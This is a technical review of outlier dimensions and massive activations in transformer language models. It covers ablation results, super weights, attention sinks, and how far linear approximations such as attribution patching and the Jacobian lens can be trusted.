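In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) identified outlier dimensions from BERT's weights. Each BERT layer ends with a normalization that has a learned scale and shift for every coordinate. They looked for coordinates whose scale and shift were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. Two of BERT-base's 768 coordinates qualified, 308 and 381.

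They disable a coordinate by setting its scale and shift to zero in all 12 layers, which makes that coordinate zero in every layer's output. This changes 24 of the model's 110 million parameters. The table gives the models' loss when they fill in missing words in Wikipedia text.

| Model | Parameters set to zero | Intact | Random coordinates disabled | Outlier dimensions disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
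| BERT-base | 48 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 144 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 72 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa | 48 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

Disabling 48 parameters in RoBERTa multiplied perplexity by about 350. In BERT-base, disabling the outlier coordinates in only the first or the last layer had little effect, but disabling them in more layers did more damage.

Loss also rose in three other models, from 4.8 to 8.1 in ELECTRA, from 5.2 to 8.4 in XLNet and from 3.1 to 4.4 in BART. GPT-2 Large seemed more robust, since disabling one coordinate raised its loss only from 3.0 to 3.2. Kovaleva and colleagues attribute this to its size, but the intervention was also milder. GPT-2 has no normalization at the end of a layer, so they zeroed the weights with which each MLP writes to the coordinate, leaving in place whatever the embedding and attention had written there.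 Disabling six coordinates at once raised GPT-2's perplexity more than 300-fold.

Fine-tuning can remove the model's dependence on these coordinates. When Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on language-understanding tasks and then disabled both coordinates, its score fell by 27.9 points on an inference task and 44.1 on a sentence-similarity task. When they disabled the coordinates before fine-tuning, no score fell by more than 2.9 points.

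*Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) replicated the effect. Disabling both coordinates in BERT-base lowered accuracy on the inference task from 84.5% to 58.4%, while disabling two random ones had no effect. Unusual weights alone did not identify the harmful coordinates, so the paper's definition of an outlier dimension also requires that disabling it cause a minimum amount of damage. Outlier dimensions therefore matter by definition.

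They attribute the outlier dimensions to word frequency, because the values at these coordinates correlate with how often a token occurs in the training text. With the coordinates disabled, BERT predicts common words more often and rare ones less often, and its attention no longer concentrates on punctuation and special tokens. A speech model and a protein model, with vocabularies of only 30 to 40 symbols, had no outlier dimensions. But a vision transformer did, and disabling two coordinates lowered its accuracy on a 100-class image task from 92.5% to 84.9%. Image patches have no vocabulary in the usual sense, so word frequency can't be the whole explanation.

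### Zero against mean

Sun, Chen and colleagues call an activation massive if its size exceeds 100 and is around 1,000 times the median or more. In Llama 2 7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values that one layer produces for a short sentence are massive. They occur at coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or newline. The largest is about 2,600, compared with a median size of 0.2. In Gemma 3, according to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), the values can exceed the range of 16-bit numbers, about 65,500, and become infinite.

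Sun, Chen and colleagues tested what the values contribute by replacing them with either zero or their average over 100 texts. They did this only in the layer where the values first appear and let the rest of the model run as usual. The next table gives the perplexity on three collections of text and the average accuracy on five question-answering tasks.

| Model | Massive activations | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
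|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| | Set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| | Set to mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| | Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| | Set to mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero had no effect. The mean is the same for every text, so the later layers depend on a large constant being present, not on text-specific information in the exact size of these values. The location of the value could still be informative, because the first full stop comes at different places in different texts and the experiment doesn't change locations.

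The result also shows that the length of a perturbation can be a poor predictor of its effect. Across texts, the largest value in Llama 2 7B has a standard deviation of 141. If ordinary coordinates are normally distributed with a median size of 0.2, an ordinary token's whole vector has a length of about 19. Replacing the largest value with its mean therefore typically moves the activation by several times that length, with almost no effect on the output.

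### What zeroing does to normalization

Normalization explains much of this difference. Consider a vector with 4,095 coordinates at 0.5 and one at 1,000. Its length is 1,000.5. RMSNorm rescales it to length 64, which makes the large coordinate 63.97 and each of the others 0.032. If the large coordinate is set to zero, the length before normalization is 32, and each of the others becomes 1.00 after normalization, about 31 times as large as before.

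| Large coordinate | Length of the vector | Large coordinate after RMSNorm | Each other coordinate after RMSNorm | Change in direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000.5 | 63.97 | 0.032 | 0° |
| 1,055 | 1,055.5 | 63.97 | 0.030 | 0.1° |
| 500 | 501.0 | 63.87 | 0.064 | 1.8° |
| 100 | 105.0 | 60.96 | 0.305 | 15.9° |
| 0 | 32.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 88.2° |

Lowering the coordinate from 1,000 to 500 turns the vector by less than 2°, but lowering it from 500 to 0 turns it by another 86°. The first-order prediction, using the normalization Jacobian at the original vector, is that setting the coordinate to zero doubles the other normalized coordinates, from 0.032 to 0.064. They actually rise to 1.00, so the change is about 30 times the predicted one.

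Normalization also almost erases other small changes at such a token. It shrinks a perturbation perpendicular to a vector of length 3,000 to about 2% of its size, but enlarges one perpendicular to an ordinary vector of length 19 about 3.4-fold.

### Attention sinks and constant updates

A head computes its keys and values from normalized vectors. At a token with massive activations, the normalized vector is almost zero except at the few large coordinates, so the vector and its key and value are nearly the same whatever the token is. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that most attention scores between ordinary tokens are negative, while scores towards tokens with massive activations are slightly positive. The softmax therefore gives these tokens most of the weight. Researchers call such a token an *attention sink*.

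Because the value vectors are nearly constant, the sinks add almost the same vector to the attention output at every position. This vector acts like the offset $b$ in $Wx + b$, except that the model stores it in a token instead of a parameter. Setting the massive activations to zero removes the special tokens' distinctive keys and values, so the later layers presumably lose this constant and attend to other tokens instead.

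The order in which the two appear is consistent with this account. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appear two layers before attention to the first token rises in GPT-2, one layer before in Pythia, and at the same layer in a Llama model. It also describes experiments that clamped three massive coordinates to zero or to their median after every layer, and concludes that the causal relation between massive activations and attention depends on the architecture.

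Zeroing a single coordinate doesn't always cause a collapse. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) zeroed the largest coordinate of Llama 3.1 8B and found only a minor drop in accuracy on a small set of mathematics problems. The same test on LLaDA-8B, which generates text by filling in masked tokens rather than writing left to right, made the model repeat itself. LLaDA has one coordinate that is up to five times as large as the next and stays large at every position, while Llama's top five are similar in size.

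Normalization may explain the contrast. If a vector has two coordinates at 1,000 and one drops to zero, the remaining coordinates grow only 1.4-fold after normalization, because the other large value still sets the scale. Zeroing all of Llama 2's massive activations together caused its collapse.

### One weight behind a large value

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, traced massive activations to single parameters. In the original Llama 7B, one entry of the matrix that writes an early MLP's output into the residual stream multiplies an already large hidden unit, producing the massive activation. Setting this entry, which they call a *super weight*, to zero shrank the massive activation by 75%.

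| Llama 7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity, C4 | Perplexity, WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.11 | 7.08 | 5.67 |
| Super weight removed | 35.14 | 763.65 | 1,211.11 |
| 7,000 other largest weights removed | 69.22 | 7.57 | 6.08 |
| Super weight removed, activation restored | 50.09 | 476.23 | 720.57 |

Most of the models they examined have at most three super weights, but Phi-3-mini has six. The super weights in Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B write to coordinates 2533, 4743 and 2070 respectively, where Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations. Removing Llama 7B's super weight shifts probability towards common words, much as removing BERT's outlier dimensions does. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while without the super weight its top prediction is "the", at 9.0%.

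The last row of the table shows that losing the massive activation explains only part of the damage. Yu and colleagues estimate that restoring it recovers about 42% of the lost quality. This is probably too high, because two of the seven restored accuracies match the intact model's to the last digit, while the other five are far below the intact model's. Those five tasks recover by about 31%, and the loss per token recovers by only about 10%. The rest of the damage may come from other tokens, since the same weight writes to the same coordinate at every position.

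*Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) similarly finds that, after compression of the matrix that holds the super weight in Llama 2 7B, restoring that weight was necessary but not sufficient to recover the activations.

### How the values form

The MLP that creates the large value needs an unusual input as well as an unusual weight. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, studied the gated MLPs of Llama and Qwen models. For tokens that acquire massive activations, these MLPs operate in the range where their output is quadratic. At each massive coordinate $k$, a single direction $s$ dominates the response to the normalized input $\tilde h$:

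$$\mathrm{MLP}(\tilde h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\cos^2\theta .$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is the amplification strength, and $\theta$ is the angle between the input and the unit vector $s$. With $d = 4096$ and $\lambda_k = 1$, an input along $s$ gives an output of 4,096, and an input at 60° to it gives 1,024. A random input typically gives about 1. The massive coordinates share almost the same $s$, so they become large together and in fixed proportions.

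The first token reaches this direction because it can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. In the early layers, this map turns the token towards $s$. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each vocabulary item first in a text, and in all seven models at least 98% of the items acquired massive activations. The same items rarely did so at later positions. Full stops and newlines attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so they reach this direction in a similar way.

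*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) narrows the trigger to one coordinate of the MLP's input, whose position is fixed in each model. The massive activation appears when this coordinate is large enough or, in some models, small enough. This fits the quadratic account if $s$ points mostly along that coordinate.

The large value then stays in the residual stream, because later blocks add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller at those coordinates. Near the end of the network, one or more blocks cancel it by writing values of similar size and opposite sign.

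The role of the training procedure is less clear. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) attributes the large coordinates to the optimizer rather than the architecture, and describes their growth in its title as "weight-decay-driven". Weight decay is a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights. In 7B models trained by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the largest activation was 3,818 with weight decay and 12,275 without it. Weight decay may shape how the values grow, but these models show that large values don't require it.

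### Models without massive activations

If a model uses massive activations to store a constant, giving it another place for the constant should make them unnecessary. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value, independent of the text, in every attention head. The trained model had no massive activations and performed as well as the standard one.

Two simpler changes left the massive activations in place. One modified the softmax so that a head could attend to an extra position whose key and value are zero, and the other added a learned constant to each head's output. To remove the activations, the constant apparently has to come with a key that can compete for attention.

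Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied the architecture of a Llama-style 7B model and trained each version on 100 billion tokens. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-normalization | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| GELU instead of SwiGLU | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Extra normalization of each sublayer's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
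| The same, with input normalization in attention only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| A bounded function of each coordinate instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Attention sinks survive in every version, so they don't depend on massive activations. Gated attention, which multiplies attention outputs by a learned factor, removed both the sinks and the massive activations when the factor depended on the current activation and each head or channel had its own factor. Perplexity hardly changed. Factors that depended only on the position or the token's embedding left strong sinks in place.

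Perplexity, sink ratio and activation size all describe the undisturbed model, so these measurements don't show whether the altered models are also less sensitive to perturbations. Normalization gives some reason to expect that they are. If the other coordinates are near 0.5, as in the example above, normalization enlarges them about 119-fold when a coordinate at 3,818 is zeroed, but only threefold when the zeroed coordinate is at 92. However, a model that stores its constant in a learned key and value may depend just as heavily on those parameters. Testing their sensitivity would require repeating the zero-against-mean experiment on the altered models and also deleting the new parameters.

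### How a few coordinates distort measurements

Extreme coordinates can dominate almost any summary of the residual stream, including the average length of its vectors. The two largest values in Llama 2 7B produce a vector of length 3,044. In a text of 128 tokens where the other vectors have length 19, that one vector more than doubles the average.

Outlier coordinates distort cosine similarity even more. If two vectors both have 1,000 at one coordinate, and at every other coordinate one has 0.5 and the other has −0.5, their cosine similarity is 0.998, even though they are opposite at all but one coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found the same problem in real models. In one layer of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed more than 99% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens. In the last layer of GPT-2, three coordinates contributed 97%.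 With those three removed, the remaining 765 explained only 23% of the variation in the original similarities.

Timkey and van Schijndel also set single coordinates to zero and measured the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions. The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones whose removal changed the predictions most. This appears to contradict the damage found in BERT, but they changed only one layer at a time, and only among the last four. Kovaleva and colleagues had seen little damage from changing the last layer alone, so these coordinates may matter more in earlier layers.

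Scores based on variance can look excellent for the same reason. If only the first token in the same 128-token text has massive activations, it accounts for about 99.5% of the variance. The skip connection copies its large values to the next layer, so a matrix that predicts only those values has a linearity score of about 0.995. With 4,096 tokens per text, the first token still accounts for 86% of the variance. A published score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper reports whether the first token was included.

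The effective rank of an activation matrix also has this weakness. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes how one very long token vector creates a dominant singular value and lowers the entropy of the representation. For example, a matrix of 99 mutually perpendicular vectors of length 19 has an effective rank of 99. Adding one vector of length 3,044, perpendicular to all the others, lowers it to 1.04.

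Timkey and van Schijndel standardized each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which brought cosine similarity closer to human judgements of word similarity. Standardization suits outlier dimensions, which are large on most tokens. It works less well for massive activations, because a single value of 2,622 among 128 tokens gives its coordinate a standard deviation of about 231, and dividing by that shrinks an ordinary variation of 0.3 to almost nothing. Leaving out the affected tokens when computing the mean and standard deviation avoids this.

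## How far a linear approximation can be trusted

The Jacobian always predicts the effect of a small enough perturbation, so what matters in practice is how large a perturbation can be before the prediction fails. Let $M$ be one number from the model's output, such as the log-probability of a token, regarded as a function of a single activation $a$. For a step $\delta$,

$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) = g\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \Phi(\delta).$$

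Here $g$ is the gradient, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives (the *Hessian*), and $\Phi$ collects the terms of third order and above. If we take only a fraction $t$ of the step, the linear term shrinks in proportion to $t$ and the second-order term in proportion to $t^2$. The two are equally large at

$$t^* = \frac{2\,|g\cdot\delta|}{|\delta^\top H\,\delta|}.$$

$t^*$ is a rough radius of validity for the linear approximation, measured as a fraction of the step. If $t^*$ is 0.5, the second-order term is a tenth the size of the linear term 5% of the way along the step, and the two are equal in size halfway along.

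### A threshold beyond the radius

The sigmoid $f(x) = 1/(1 + e^{5-x})$ rises from almost 0 to almost 1 and passes 0.5 at $x = 5$. Its slope at $x = 0$ is 0.0066. An attention head's weight on one of two positions follows a similar curve as the difference between their scores changes.

| Step from $x = 0$ | Linear prediction | With the second-order term | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0013 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
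| 2 | 0.013 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.99 |

The linear approximation can be trusted within a radius of about 2. For a step of 10, it predicts a change of 0.07, but the output changes by 0.99. Adding the second-order term improves the prediction but still accounts for less than half of the change.

The radius does not show how far away a threshold is. If we move the midpoint from 5 to 20, the radius at $x = 0$ is still about 2, because the curve grows at nearly the same relative rate all along its lower tail. At the midpoint, the second derivative is zero, so the radius is infinite. But for a step of 5 from there, the linear approximation gives a rise of 1.25, while the actual rise is 0.49.

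### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the effect of every replacement from a single gradient, as $g\cdot\delta$, where $\delta$ is the new activation minus the old one. The size of $\delta$ depends on the two prompts, so it can exceed the radius within which the linear approximation is accurate.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two situations in which attribution patching gives an important component an estimate near zero. One is saturated attention, where the gradient predicts almost no effect from a new query or key even if it would move the head's attention elsewhere. To fix this, they recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only after that step.

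The other situation is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the answer's logit by 1.00 along one path through the network and lowers it by 0.98 along another. The net estimate is 0.02, and a 5% error on either path would be more than twice that. Kramár and colleagues randomly drop parts of the backward pass so the two paths don't always cancel. To bound what the method still misses, they patch the components with large estimates directly and then patch random subsets of the rest.

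Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the network after the patched component. For MLP neurons, the curvature of the final output was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction.

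Their *reliability score* for a patch is $1/t^*$, so a score above 1 means the replacement goes beyond the radius. In the sigmoid example, a step of 10 has a score of 4.9. They also add the second-order term to the estimate, which takes one extra backward pass. For large replacements, they split the step into $K$ parts and measure the slope and curvature again at the start of each. The remaining error should then fall as $1/K^2$. Five parts are enough in the sigmoid example, giving an estimate of 0.994 when the true value is 0.987.

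The table shows how this works in language models. The error is averaged over the five components with the largest true effects and given as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the names task, the model has to pick the right person's name.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order correction | Five smaller steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
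| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

In Pythia, the replacements go so far beyond the radius that a single correction overshoots and doubles the error. Zhang and Wang write that one correction lowers the error on attention heads by 72% to 90%, but the error fell that much in only one of the 14 model-task pairs in their main comparison.

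The results on the factual tasks are harder to explain. Adding up the gradient along the path gives the exact effect if the steps are small enough, so going from one step to five should remove most of the error, but in Gemma 2 9B it removes almost none. Either the output jumps somewhere between the measured points, as it would at a plateau boundary, or the gradient and the patch don't measure quite the same quantity. Running many more steps on a few prompts would distinguish these explanations.

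The reliability score catches most of the badly wrong estimates but also flags many others. Zhang and Wang tested it on 3,600 attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of them and caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. These figures imply that about 3% of the unflagged estimates were wrong by more than half. On GPT-2's names task, correcting only the components with scores above 0.1 achieved 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, with 28% of the computation.

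The largest errors can make important components look unimportant. For example, a GPT-2 attention head that detects repeated names has the seventh-largest true effect on the names task, but attribution patching underestimates that effect 4.4-fold and ranks the head 27th. The head's reliability score is 1.32, and the second-order correction moves it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also give an upper bound on the error that remains after the correction. The bound requires a limit on how fast the curvature changes along the path, and they estimate that limit from three points. With that estimate, the bound held for 82% of the cases in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma 2 2B, so it is useful but not guaranteed to hold.

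### Reusing one Jacobian for many inputs

Attribution patching computes a new gradient for every prompt. The method in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) requires a stronger condition, that a block's Jacobian stays nearly the same across prompts. They model the transformer as a *linear time-varying system*, a linear system whose matrix can change at each step, with the layers as steps. They compute one Jacobian per block for the last token, at an activation averaged over many prompts, and design a controller that uses these matrices for all later text.

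To test the assumption, they sampled 50 Jacobians per layer of Gemma 2 2B and compared every pair with the score

$$\mathrm{sim}_m(W, X) = \frac{\|\Sigma_W U_W^\top U_X \Sigma_X\|_*}{\|\Sigma_W\|_F\,\|\Sigma_X\|_F}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ contains the $m$ largest singular values, $U$ contains the matching output directions, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. For prompts on unrelated subjects, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts about a single concept, such as clouds, the score varied less with depth and was about 0.5 in the middle layers. The patterns were similar in three Qwen and Llama models.

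These scores are not evidence of constancy, because the formula leaves out the input directions and divides out the overall size of each matrix. Take $m = 1$ and the matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} -3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Their score is 1, but they send the perturbation $(1, 0)$ in opposite directions. The score can also be 0 for two Jacobians that are nearly the same. For example, one block might stretch the first coordinate by a factor of 1.01 and leave the second unchanged, while another stretches the second by 1.01 and leaves the first unchanged. Their leading output directions are perpendicular, but their effects on any perturbation differ by at most 1% of the perturbation's length.

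The score can also depend almost entirely on a few dominant directions. If two Jacobians each have one singular value of 100 and nine of 1, they score at least 0.999 even if they share only the top output direction. Skifstad and colleagues do report that a small number of singular values dominate each Jacobian.

The skip connection adds the same identity matrix to every Jacobian, which brings the matrices closer together. But the identity favours no direction, so it cannot make two blocks share their leading output directions. The scores of 0.8 must therefore come from something the updates have in common. The skip connection also makes errors look smaller when a stored Jacobian is used to predict perturbations, much as it raises the linearity score. If the update's response is a tenth as long as the perturbation and the Jacobian gets half of that response wrong, the prediction for the whole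 block is off by only about 5%.

Skifstad and colleagues also derive a bound on how far the steered activations can drift from their targets. The bound assumes that the error of each block's linear prediction is at most $\tfrac12 L\|\delta\|^2$ for some constant $L$. To estimate $L$, they ran the controller on sampled prompts, computed $2\|r\|/\|\delta\|^2$ from each observed error $r$, and took the largest value at each layer. The measured drift stayed below the bound in ten test runs per model.

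That agreement is weak support, because the maximum over a set of samples always bounds those same samples. If the estimate used ten runs, a new run from the same source would exceed the maximum at a given layer about one time in eleven. The estimate also depends on which step sizes occurred in the runs. In the sigmoid example, the error for a step of 10 gives $L = 0.018$. With that constant, the bound on the error for a step of 5 is 0.23, but the actual error is 0.46.

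The controller also remeasures and corrects the activation at every layer, so the test covers only the deviations that remain while it is running. On Japanese and adversarial prompts, the linear predictions got worse and the bound became looser, but the drift stayed stable. One could test the accuracy of the stored matrices by applying them to perturbations on new prompts, without the controller, and scoring only the predicted change in the update.

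### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in July 2026, replaces the Jacobians of many texts with their average. It takes the Jacobian from the residual stream $x$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ to the final layer at the same or a later position $t'$, and averages it over positions and prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathrm{mean}_{\,\text{prompts},\; t,\; t' \ge t}\left(\frac{\partial x_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial x_{\ell,\,t}}\right).$$

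To read an activation $h$, the lens computes $J_\ell h$ and decodes it into token probabilities as if it were the final residual stream. The most probable tokens are supposed to show what the activation makes the model more likely to say across contexts, now or later in the text.

If we add the same small vector $\delta$ to the stream in many different texts, the average first-order change in the final layer is, by construction, $J_\ell\delta$, where $J_\ell$ is the average Jacobian. The lens, however, multiplies $J_\ell$ by the entire activation, which is far larger than the small changes a Jacobian describes, and it leaves out the offset of the linear approximation. Its readings therefore need a separate justification.

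Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, propose one that connects the lens to regression. Let $f$ be the map from the activation $h$ to the average of the final-layer vectors at that position and later ones. Integration by parts gives

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = -\mathbb{E}\big[f(h)\,s(h)^\top\big], \qquad s(h) = \nabla \log p(h),$$

where $p$ is the probability density of the activations. If the activations are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then $s(h) = -\Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)$, and the right-hand side becomes $\mathrm{Cov}(f, h)\,\Sigma^{-1}$. This is the slope of the best linear fit over the whole dataset, so under that condition the average Jacobian is the regression matrix.

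Averaging slopes can thus give useful predictions even when the individual slopes are useless. The slopes of the rippled line $x + 0.1\sin(50x)$ vary widely, but on $[-1, 1]$ their average is 0.97, close to the regression slope of 0.99.

The result can fail badly for other distributions. Suppose that half of the activations in the sigmoid example lie close to 0 and half close to 10. The regression slope is then 0.099, since the output rises by 0.99 over a distance of 10. The average Jacobian is only 0.0066, because no activation lies on the steep part of the sigmoid. If the activations instead followed a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, both numbers would be about 0.075. If a transformer's activations sit on plateaus, they could plausibly form two such clusters with a threshold between them, and the average Jacobian would then leave out almost all of the threshold's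 effect on the output.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) rejects the regression argument for a similar reason, noting that massive activations and outlier dimensions make real activations far from normal. Yan and colleagues do allow for this, with one error term for the curvature of $f$ and another for the departure from normality. In Qwen3-8B both terms are larger for early layers, which fits the lens's failure there.

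Their formula for the total, however, adds a squared error in the output to a squared difference between two matrices, and these have different units. If $D$ is the regression matrix minus the average Jacobian, the total squared error is

$$\varepsilon^2 = \varepsilon_{\text{lin}}^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big(D\,\Sigma\,D^\top\big),$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{lin}}^2$ is the error of the best linear fit, as long as both approximations use the best offset. The covariance makes errors along high-variance coordinates count more, so outlier dimensions could dominate the total.

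### What an average keeps

The alternative in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* does not depend on the distribution of activations. Let $K(c, \tau)$ be the Jacobian from one position in context $c$ to the final layer $\tau$ tokens later. For a unit vector $v$, the length of the lens's response is a product of three factors:

$$\|J v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

The magnitude $a$ is the average length of the response $K(c,\tau)v$. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the responses at different later tokens agree, and the context coherence $\rho_c$ does the same for different texts. The lens therefore favours directions whose effects are large, steady from token to token, and similar in every text. A direction for a persistent topic can have all three properties. A direction whose effect changes sign at every token has a lag coherence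 of almost 0 and disappears from the average, however strong its effect on each token.

The average Jacobian can miss a feature's effect when that effect depends on the context. If a direction raises a logit by 5 in half of the texts and lowers it by 5 in the other half, the average Jacobian predicts no effect, which is wrong in every text. Averaging can also hide how unevenly the individual Jacobians stretch. If one matrix stretches two coordinates by 4 and 1 and another stretches them by 1 and 4, their average stretches both by 2.5.

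The paper compares individual Jacobians with their average in four models with between 2 and 14 billion parameters. For each model, it uses 768 Jacobians from the middle block to the last block, one token ahead, on texts ranging from Wikipedia articles to recipes. In all four models, the singular values and leading directions of the average matrix were clearly different from those of individual matrices.

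The lens can select a direction that holds an arbitrarily small share of the activations' variance, because none of the three factors depends on how much the activations vary along $v$. Consistent with this, Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens's directions never account for more than 10% of the variance. The lens therefore avoids a weakness of the linearity score, which depends mostly on the high-variance directions.

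The paper tested the theory's predictions on two-layer transformers trained on artificial sequences generated by three hidden states. It varied how long each state persists, how fast it rotates, and how reliably the context reveals it. The lens ranked the states as predicted in every training run when persistence varied, and in all but one run, at one of the two layers, when rotation speed varied. When one state's effect flipped at random with the context, an ideal predictor had a context coherence of 0, but the transformers' coherence was much higher. The transformers may have learned to process the state in a way that depends less on context, which the theory did not predict.

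The paper also tries to keep responses from cancelling across tokens by multiplying each Jacobian by $e^{-i\omega\tau}$ before averaging. With $\omega = \pi$ the weights alternate in sign, so a response that also alternates adds up instead of cancelling. In the artificial models, changing $\omega$ selected hidden states with different rotation speeds, but the paper does not test this on a full-size language model.

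Yan and colleagues worked with Qwen3-8B and found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the squared size of the Jacobians. They rebuilt the lens from selected pairs only, and counted the combinations of layer and position at which an expected intermediate concept appeared among the ten most likely tokens. Averaged over six tasks, the counts were:

| Position pairs in the average | Combinations that reveal the concept |
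|---|---|
| All | 18.7 |
| Largest 20% of Jacobians | 22.1 |
| Largest 1% of Jacobians | 16.5 |
| Same position only ($t' = t$) | 17.1 |
| Different positions only | 15.0 |

Dropping the smaller Jacobians therefore helps up to a point, which suggests they add more noise than information. The lens built from same-position pairs does almost as well as the full one, but part of its output comes from a copy of $h$ that the skip connections carry unchanged to the final layer at the same position. An older method, the *logit lens*, uses only this copy, multiplying $h$ directly by the output matrix. It would be the natural baseline for measuring how much the Jacobians add, but Yan and colleagues compare only versions of the Jacobian lens.
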